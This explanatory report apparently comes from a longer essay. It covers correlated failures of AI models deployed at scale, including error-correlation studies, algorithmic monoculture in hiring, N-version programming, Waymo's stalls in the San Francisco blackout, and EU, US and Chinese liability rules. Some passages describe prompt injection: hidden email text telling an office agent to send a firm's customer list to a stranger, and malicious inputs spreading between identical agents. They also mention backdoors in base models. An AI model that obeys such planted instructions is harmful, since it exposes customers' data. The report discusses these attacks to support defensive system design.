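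The researchers also compared models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. Between families, the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten models are worth about 2.2 independent ones. That is an improvement, but at this correlation no number of models could be worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

Much of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to favour the answers that people or other models rate more highly. In Tulu 3, an open model family with published versions from before and after this stage, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Developers use this training to make models more helpful and safer, so improving each model may make a fleet less varied. Giving the Llama copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60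 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. All the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations because models trained on internet text have probably read the same misconceptions.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer much more often than they would have by choosing among the wrong answers at random.

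| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Added if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Added if both are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

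"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above the average. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, high accuracy increased agreement between models far more than coming from the same company did. The best models from two different companies may therefore be more alike than a buyer would expect.

Some pairs of models made the same mistakes for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection. A customer who bought both as a precaution would have gained almost no extra protection.

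These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. They aren't correlations, so they can't be used in the formula for the effective number. They matter most for voting, because two models that choose the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Spiro asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

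### Does agreement prove that models are alike?

Two unrelated models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and each model answers every easy question correctly and half of the hard ones. Each model is then wrong on 10% of questions. If difficulty played no part, both would be wrong on 1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1), but both are wrong on 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Their errors have a correlation of 0.44, slightly higher than the correlation Begin and colleagues found between model families.

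Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They used item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. When they accounted for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Their next experiment showed that this adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found little unusual agreement, because a question that all of those models missed looked hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the similarity between OpenAI's models became visible. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement. Anyone who reports "too much" agreement therefore has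 to state which baseline and which set of models they used.

Spiro's forecasting result has a related weakness. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast probability. Two strangers who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. The comparison with people doesn't fully solve this, because the human figures come from other research.

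A baseline helps a fleet operator choose a remedy, but the operator doesn't need one to measure the damage. A thousand cars that stop at the same kind of junction block the streets whether they share a flaw or the junction is hard for any model. If the junction is hard for every model, a second supplier won't help much, and it would be better to avoid such junctions or have a person guide the cars through them.

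### How a better shared algorithm can make results worse

A shared model can cause harm without obviously failing. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

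If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own human evaluator would have given a second opinion, and might have picked a strong applicant whom the algorithm had wrongly ranked fifth. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two would hire better people in total if both used human evaluators.

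The proof depends on two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice in that same ranking. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it uses a less accurate ranking, because more good applicants are left. Several common models of ranking errors meet both conditions. An algorithm that made almost no mistakes would beat the human evaluators even if both firms used it, so the result doesn't apply to every accurate algorithm.

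Later work suggests the danger is smaller in some respects. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that total welfare can fall by at most half in a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that the overall risk doesn't seem grave. Losing half would still be a large loss, though that is the worst case.

A shared algorithm can also benefit applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) extends the theory to many firms with a fixed number of jobs. If the firms share an algorithm, an applicant whom it ranks highly gets offers from many of them and can choose the best. On average, applicants who find work get jobs they like more. However, the firms hire weaker people, and a strong applicant whom the algorithm misjudges may get no offers. The number of people without a job stays the same because the number of jobs is fixed.

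Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models rank real résumés. In a simulated market where every firm used the same model, applicants got jobs nearer the top of their lists, as predicted. Applying to many firms also helped less. Applicants to 30 firms were about twice as likely to get a job as applicants to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

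In a separate simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates, but applying to more firms would have helped them much less than they might expect. A business program that adds a button for ranking applicants could create the same pattern among thousands of small employers, none of which had chosen a model.

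### Why devices fail together

Correlated failures have several causes, and replacing the model doesn't fix all of them.

| Cause | How devices come to fail together | Would a different model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Every copy has the same flaw | Yes, unless it comes from the same base model |
| Shared training data | Different models learn the same error or have the same gap | Only if its data are different |
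| Shared surroundings | One unusual event affects many devices | Only if it handles the event better |
| Shared support services | Too many devices need the same staff, server or network | Usually not |
| Spread between devices | One affected device affects others | Yes, if the same attack doesn't work on it |

Products that look different can share weights because their models come from one base model, as Apple's phone and server models may. Shared software can also make many devices fail at once, even without a shared model, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

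Shared data can cause separately trained models to fail on the same people, an idea that *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the component-sharing hypothesis. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when a company can avoid this without collecting more data. Some errors come from random choices during training, such as the starting weights, so models trained on the same data with different random choices may make different errors. Other errors come from gaps in the data. If the data contain no examples of some group of people, every model trained on that data may misjudge that group.

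The chance of such a gap is calculated in the same way as the chance of missing a rare fault. If a group makes up one in 10,000 people, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none of its members. A sample of 30,000 reduces this to 5%, and one of 70,000 to about 0.1%. Training data are rarely a random sample, so a group can be missing from a much larger dataset.

Failures can also spread between devices that exchange messages. Researchers have simulated groups of identical agents in which one agent receives a malicious input and passes it on to others. Because the agents are identical, an input that works on one works on all. If each affected agent sends the input to three new agents and all of them are vulnerable, the number of newly affected agents triples each round and passes 59,000 after ten rounds. If fewer than a third are vulnerable, each affected agent affects less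 than one other on average, and the spread dies out. Variety helps more here than in averaging, because it can stop a failure from spreading as well as reduce its size.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood in the road while they waited.

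ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that, in Waymo's data, nearly 1,600 stoppages lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars may have been lower, since one car can stop more than once. According to SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 city hearing, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout.

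KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the phone line Waymo provides for such calls. Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If all 70 were on duty and each request took one minute, they could answer 4,200 requests an hour, more than enough for each car to need help once an hour. But if 1,000 cars in one city asked at the same moment, the last would wait about 14 minutes. The waiting cars would cause traffic jams, which could prompt more requests. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could mean moving the cars in a particular order.

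Requesting human help in uncertain situations is a sensible rule for one car. It failed in the blackout because many cars requested help from the same staff at the same time. Testing a single car at a dark junction would probably not have revealed the problem, since a remote worker would have answered promptly.

Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then updated the whole fleet so that the cars would take regional power cuts into account and send fewer requests for help. The update should help in the next blackout but may not help in other kinds of emergency. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.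 At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. The mayor later called for tighter state rules, and a city supervisor asked Waymo about another traffic breakdown on 4 July, according to KQED.

In a similar failure on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", The Express Tribune (2026) reported the next day. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Neither report identifies the fault, so it is unclear whether the cars' software or a service they all relied on was responsible.

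### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Decades ago, engineers hoped that using different versions of a program would protect against software failures. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the majority decides the output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

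Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately and could not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

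Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. The students had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to the way people develop the programs would do little to prevent this.

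*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of initial test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so changing the model or the language could not remove them.

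Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been below one, so a company that assumed independence would have underestimated its risk more than a hundredfold. Using models from different suppliers is therefore worth considering for important decisions, but the company has to measure their joint failure rate by testing all the models on the same questions.

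### The cost of variety

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* independent versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as one, and that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. But a company with four models in its fleet also has to pay to test and update each one, and to keep old copies of each for rollbacks.

The company also learns about each model more slowly when it splits its devices between several. If a million devices run one model, and each has a one-in-10-million chance per day of showing a fault, the fault will probably appear within 30 days. If the company divides the devices equally between four models and only one has the fault, it needs about 120 days for the same chance of seeing it.

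Variety also makes small failures more common. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. A fleet with one model has a 1% chance of losing every device. A fleet split evenly among four independent models has about a 4% chance of losing at least a quarter of its devices, but only a one-in-100-million chance of losing them all. The average number of lost devices is the same in both fleets. A hospital that must always have some working monitors should prefer four models. For a phone feature that summarises messages, one well-tested model is probably better, because a failure does limited harm and a single update can repair every copy.

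### Fallbacks and limits on simultaneous action

A fallback that doesn't use AI can keep a device working when its model fails. For example, a heating system can return to a fixed timetable, and a hospital can use paper forms. Simple programs have bugs too, but they are unlikely to have the same flaw as a language model. The fallback must not depend on whatever caused the failure. A heating system can't load a timetable from a server if the network is down, and hospital staff need to remember how to fill in the forms.

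Some systems compare the outputs of two programs and switch to a safe state if they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an early example from Swedish railways around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. The comparison catches faults in one program but misses faults that affect both in the same way. The safe state must also be safe when the whole fleet enters it at once. Stopping is often safe for one robotaxi, but more than a thousand stoppages in one evening delayed emergency crews.

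Operators can also limit how many devices do the same thing at once. If 100,000 electric heaters, each using 2 kilowatts, all turn on at six o'clock in response to a cheap-electricity signal, demand suddenly rises by 200 megawatts. If each heater instead waits a random time of up to an hour and then runs for 15 minutes, no more than about a quarter are on at once, and their demand peaks at about 50 megawatts. The heaters can all run the same model, because the random delay spreads out their demand.

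Similar limits could apply to how many robotaxis are in one district, or how many orders purchasing assistants can send to a supplier in an hour. The robotaxi limit could depend on how many stalled cars the operator can clear, and fall when remote staff are busy. Devices should be able to apply a basic limit themselves if they lose contact with the operator. Limits can't help with actions that are urgent for every device, such as braking, and a limit that is too strict can cause harm by delaying useful work. An operator can find such problems by simulating thousands of simultaneous requests, and by practising with real staff what to do when phone lines and remote support are overloaded.

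## Who is responsible for a model inside another company's product?

Fallbacks, limits and emergency drills cost money, and a company may skip them unless the law holds it responsible for what goes wrong. With an embedded model, it can be hard to tell which company should be responsible.

Suppose a gas boiler takes instructions in ordinary language. A developer trained the 3-billion-parameter base model and published its weights for free. A second company fine-tuned the model on heating requests and sold the result to a boiler maker, which runs it in the boiler's controller. A shop sells the boiler to a family. While on holiday in January, the family types "do not turn the heating off" into the boiler's app. The model misses the "not" and shuts the boiler down. A pipe freezes, bursts and floods the kitchen.

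| Company | What it knows | What it can change | Its main duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The training data and test results, but perhaps not that boilers use the model | Future releases | Documentation and copyright duties, fewer if the model is free and open |
| Fine-tuning company | Which base model it used, and the added examples | The fine-tuned model | Informing the boiler maker, and securing any software it sells |
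| Boiler maker | What the model controls, and what customers complain about | Updates, restrictions and fallbacks in every connected boiler | Safety, security, reporting and compensation |
| Shop | Who bought a boiler | Whether to keep selling it | Checking labels, and naming the maker or importer |

The developer is best placed to find out why the model drops the word, but it can't reach the boilers. The boiler maker can reach them, but may not be able to retrain the model.

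### Who does what under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer, who uses an AI system professionally. The base-model developer is the model provider. The boiler maker is the system provider because it sells the system under its own name. A housing association that heated its flats with these boilers would be a deployer. The family has no duties because the Act doesn't cover personal use.

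Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the models pose systemic risk, so the fine-tuning company may have had only a model card to go on. Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

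Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on the same text would take just under 10²³, so its developer would probably have none of these duties.

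A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the boiler's model, this threshold is 9 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Almost no one who adapts a small model for a product will exceed the threshold, even though fine-tuning can remove safeguards with far less computation.

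A company can more easily become the provider of a high-risk system. It does so if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment. If the plumbing firm used the general model in its invoicing program to rank job applicants, the firm could become a provider, with duties written for software companies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that the original provider must give a company in that position technical documents, a list of known failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably add such a statement to their terms.

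Suppliers of models for high-risk systems must also agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and access it needs. This rule exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. It is unclear how the rule would work for the boiler's base model, since the developer could hardly sign an agreement with everyone who downloaded its weights.

### Is the boiler high-risk?

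Gas boilers need an independent examination before sale in the EU. AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, a term the EU's amendment narrowed. A feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss therefore advises providers to consider realistic failures as well as a system's stated purpose.

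A model that can switch off the heating in January could harm an elderly person as well as burst a pipe, though the boiler maker would describe its language feature as a convenience. The maker could strengthen its case by fitting an ordinary frost thermostat that the model cannot override, which would also have prevented the damage to the family's kitchen.

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, but other dates have already passed or are close.

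| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
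| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as gas boilers |

A boiler can stay exempt no matter when it is built, as long as the first unit of its type and model went on the market before August 2028. A maker could sell one boiler in July 2028 and keep selling the same design for years. It would lose the exemption if it significantly changed the design, so it has a reason to put off replacing an old model with a safer one.

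The amendment exempted machinery, such as robotic lawnmowers, from the AI Act's main requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Cars and vans were already exempt, so the plumbing firm's van falls mainly under vehicle-approval rules, including UN Regulation 156 on software updates.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. It must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so a boiler maker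 that quickly replaced its AI model would need to keep the old one.

The amendment did not postpone these duties, but they cover only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so in practice providers have little to report before then. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

Even in 2028, the boiler maker would first have to hear about the flood. A deployer such as the housing association must tell the provider about a serious incident, but the family has no such duty and may call a plumber instead.

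### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells the product under its own name. For a boiler, this is normally the company that makes it, but a shop that sold the boiler under its own brand would count as the manufacturer instead.

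From December 2027, the manufacturer must assess security risks, check components from other companies, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has written. This could help with the hospital's search for a flawed base model, because a manufacturer that found the flaw would have to tell the model's developer, who could warn everyone else.

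The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. Buyers must be told the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

A developer that publishes free and open-source software without making money from it is not a manufacturer under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. But not every open-weight model qualifies for this exemption. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, software with restricted access to its source code does not count as open source. A developer can also become a manufacturer by using a free release to make money from other products. It is unclear what "source code" means for a model whose developer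 publishes the weights but not the training data.

Open-source stewards, organisations that support free software for commercial use over the long term, fall between these cases and have lighter duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists them among those who must report exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

*AI in every product*, by another law firm, CMS, says that fine-tuning strongly suggests a "substantial modification", which makes whoever does it a manufacturer. This seems too broad. The legal test is whether a change to a product already on the market affects its security compliance or intended purpose. In the boiler example, the fine-tuning happened before the boiler went on sale, and the boiler maker is the manufacturer anyway. CMS's view matters more for a company that buys finished devices and retrains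 the models inside them.

When the model runs outside the product, the Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed or commissioned, but not an independent cloud service. If the boiler maker rented a hosted model instead, the Act would usually not cover the model's servers, but it would still cover the boiler and its connection to them. CMS warns that a provider's update can change a product's security overnight, and the boiler maker might have no say in the update.

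### Is bad behaviour a vulnerability?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability or within a month for a severe incident. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

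Manufacturers have some room to decide when the reporting period starts. The Commission's test is whether an initial assessment has given the manufacturer reasonable certainty. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the reporting website opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Manufacturers therefore have to prove the time from their own records.

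The European Union defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The duty to report one applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Many model failures do not meet that standard.

| What happens | Must the boiler maker report it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger hides an instruction in a message that the boiler's app reads, and the heating goes off | Yes, once there is reliable evidence |
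| The owner tricks the boiler into ignoring its limits | Probably not, because the owner consented |
| Researchers find a backdoor in the base model that nobody has used | No, but from December 2027 the maker must deal with it during the support period |
| The model drops "not" | Probably not, unless it counts as a severe incident |

The last case is the hardest because the Act can be read in two ways. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the availability or integrity of important functions, and heating is an important function of a boiler. The first report must say whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, which implies that some accidents count. On this reading, the manufacturer would have to report a model that wrongly shut down thousands of boilers. On a narrower reading, the Act deals with security, and a model misunderstanding a sentence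 is not a security failure. The narrower reading fits the Act's purpose better, but manufacturers may also report voluntarily, and it would be rash not to report a fleet-wide shutdown.

The technology site Forkast goes too far in arguing that misaligned behaviour by AI agents falls outside every existing framework for product security, though it is largely right about the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, as described by iTeh Standards, includes "model flaws" among AI-specific vulnerabilities, alongside poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy and robustness, and meeting the Cyber Resilience Act is not enough to satisfy them. But those requirements cover only high-risk systems, so an ordinary phone summariser that drops the word "not" may never fall under either law.

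### The new Product Liability Directive

The family with the flooded kitchen mainly wants compensation. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Under it, the family would have to prove that the boiler was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

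The family can claim the full amount from the boiler maker, even if the flaw came from another company's model. It can also claim from the fine-tuning company if that company's model was defective. A hosted model can count as part of the product if the product needs it to perform a function, so renting a model does not remove the boiler maker's liability. The shop is liable only if it fails to name the maker, an importer or its own supplier within a month. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This may protect the base-model developer, but the boiler maker remains liable for any such software it built into the boiler.

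Under the old directive, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. The new one removes this defence when the defect comes from something the maker still controls, such as an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the boiler maker learned about the dropped "not" in November and could have corrected it by Christmas, it could not defend itself by showing that the boiler passed its tests two years earlier. But the directive does not itself oblige anyone to issue updates, and a maker is not responsible if the owner refuses to install one.

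A defect may be hard to prove because the model ran on the boiler and perhaps left no log. A court can order the company to disclose only evidence that exists, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. A boiler that saved its last few instructions would make such cases easier for both sides.

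Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used solely for work. If the same boiler flooded the plumbing firm's workshop, the firm would have to rely on its contract or on national law instead.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general law that divides duties among the companies behind an AI product, so their duties depend on the product. NHTSA oversees cars through recalls and its crash-reporting order. The FDA oversees medical devices, in part through change plans agreed in advance. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees household boilers. Makers, importers and shops must tell it within 24 hours of getting information that a defect may create a substantial hazard. No general federal law sets a minimum support period for software in consumer products.

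Liability comes mostly from state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used a chatbot app heavily. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it allegedly helped develop the underlying model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on when a model's supplier is liable.

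American juries often divide blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash that happened with Autopilot on, and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share, with punitive damages, came to about $243 million. A verdict of that size may influence a carmaker as much as a regulation does, but this one came six years after the crash.

China relies more on checks before release, at least for cars. A notice from two government agencies in February 2025 requires carmakers to file software updates with the industry ministry before sending them out, and to get approval for updates that add or change automated driving. Carmakers may not use an update to hide a defect, and an update that repairs a safety defect must go through the recall system. A mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, similar to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new types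 of car since January 2026. Checks before release let officials stop a bad update before it reaches drivers, which American officials usually cannot do, but they could also delay useful updates.

### When nobody is left to fix the model

If the supplier that fine-tuned the model goes bankrupt, the boiler maker still has to handle vulnerabilities but may lack the training data and tools to correct the model. The boiler maker can prepare by having the supplier deposit the data and tools with a third party, which releases them if the supplier fails.

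If the boiler maker itself closes, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. Nobody has to take over the updates. Embodied warned the owners of its companion robots before it closed, but the warning didn't keep the robots working. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up funds for victims whom no solvent company can compensate, but doesn't require them to.

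Support can also end while the product is still in use. A boiler may last 15 years, which suggests a support period of about that length. But the maker may take into account how long its suppliers will support core components, and few model developers promise anything close to 15 years. If the maker settles on ten, it has no duty to fix vulnerabilities in the last five. The family's right to compensation also normally expires ten years after the boiler went on the market. The duty to report continues, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains, so the maker would still have to report an attack on the old boilers within 24 hours. Once support ends, it would be safer for the boiler to disable the language feature and keep working with ordinary controls.

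Some base models never had a responsible owner. An anonymous user may have uploaded the weights, or the developer may have excluded the EU from its licence. If the developer excluded the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that puts the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. That company then has to document training it knows little about, which is a good reason to choose another model. The receipt sorter on the plumbing firm's laptop may have no manufacturer to take on any duties.

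### Should duties fall on model developers or product makers?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a flaw in a base model, that is often the developer. If 2,000 companies build products on one model, the developer can test it once for a flaw such as dropped negations. Otherwise each company would have to run the same test, and many would not know to look for the flaw. The developer also knows the training data and can correct the flaw in the next release.

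Product makers are better placed than the model's developer to prevent harm that depends on how they use the model. Dropping a "not" is a nuisance in a message summary but can cause a flood when the model controls a boiler. The product maker can fit a frost thermostat as a safeguard, but the model's developer can't. The developer of a general model also can't foresee every product, and Goemans and colleagues expect this to become harder as better models allow more complex systems. They point out that putting a model in a robot can turn an ordinary error into a physical danger, and that managing this requires several companies in the supply chain to work together. If developers were liable for every such use, they might stop publishing weights or forbid many harmless uses.

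Supporters of placing duties on product makers also argue that a liable boiler maker will demand tests and guarantees from its suppliers, so the pressure reaches the developer anyway. This works when the maker pays its supplier and has some bargaining power. It fails with free model weights, where there is no contract, and works poorly for a small software company that rents a model from one of a few large developers. The Product Liability Directive weakens the pressure further by letting a manufacturer agree not to recover the compensation it pays from a small software supplier.

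It is probably best to let victims claim from the product maker, which they can identify, and to give model developers narrower duties that don't depend on knowing the product. A developer that releases a model for commercial use should test for flaws that derived models are likely to inherit, publish the results, and warn users when it learns of a new flaw. EU law already comes close to this for paid models. Its main weakness is the documentation exemption for free models, because a company that builds on free weights needs to know about their flaws as much as a paying customer does. Publishing a list of known flaws would cost a large developer very little, but the duty could discourage students and volunteers from sharing models, so it would make sense to limit it to companies that release models as part of their business.

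## Are many narrow models safer than a few general agents?

A company can give a whole job to one general AI agent or divide it among several limited models. Suppose the plumbing firm wants AI to run its office. A general agent with access to the inbox, calendar and bank account could read customers' emails, book visits, order parts and pay suppliers. In a divided system, one model would read each email and fill in a form with the customer's address and the type of fault. A second model would propose a time for the visit, and a third would choose parts from a catalogue. An ordinary program would pay suppliers on an approved list, up to a fixed limit.

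Suppose an email contains hidden text telling the AI to send the firm's customer list to a stranger. The general agent can read the list and send email, so it might follow the instruction. In the divided system, the model that reads the email can do neither. The form it fills in also has no field for the instruction, so the instruction can't travel further unless someone has added a notes box that the next model reads.

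### Drexler's services model

The case for building advanced AI from limited parts is older than today's agents. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk described a single agent that pursues its own goals and keeps improving itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a task for a client, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when people ask for them. Together they could eventually do everything a general agent could.

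Drexler applies this even to AI research, which consists of separate tasks such as designing training methods and chips or building benchmarks. Automating each task could greatly speed up progress without any system that rewrites itself. Development would also stay separate from use. For example, a developer can pool the experience of many self-driving cars, train a new version, test it and release a product that doesn't learn on the road.

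Translation is Drexler's main example of a safe service. A very good translator needs broad knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is just to turn one text into another. If developers train it for quality and efficiency, the training won't favour computation that serves any other purpose. Drexler therefore limits the model's task, not its knowledge. This makes the argument relevant to embedded models, many of which know far more than their products need. But the argument assumes that developers have optimised the system for its task, and developers who restrict a general model with a prompt have done much less than that.

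Drexler also expects "ample risks" from AI services. These services could help people build dangerous agents or give bad actors new abilities. Researchers also need to study further what conditions would stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

### Limiting each part

The 2026 position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, extends this idea to parts that can plan and respond to incentives. It proposes that developers deliberately limit each part, even when a more capable one is available.

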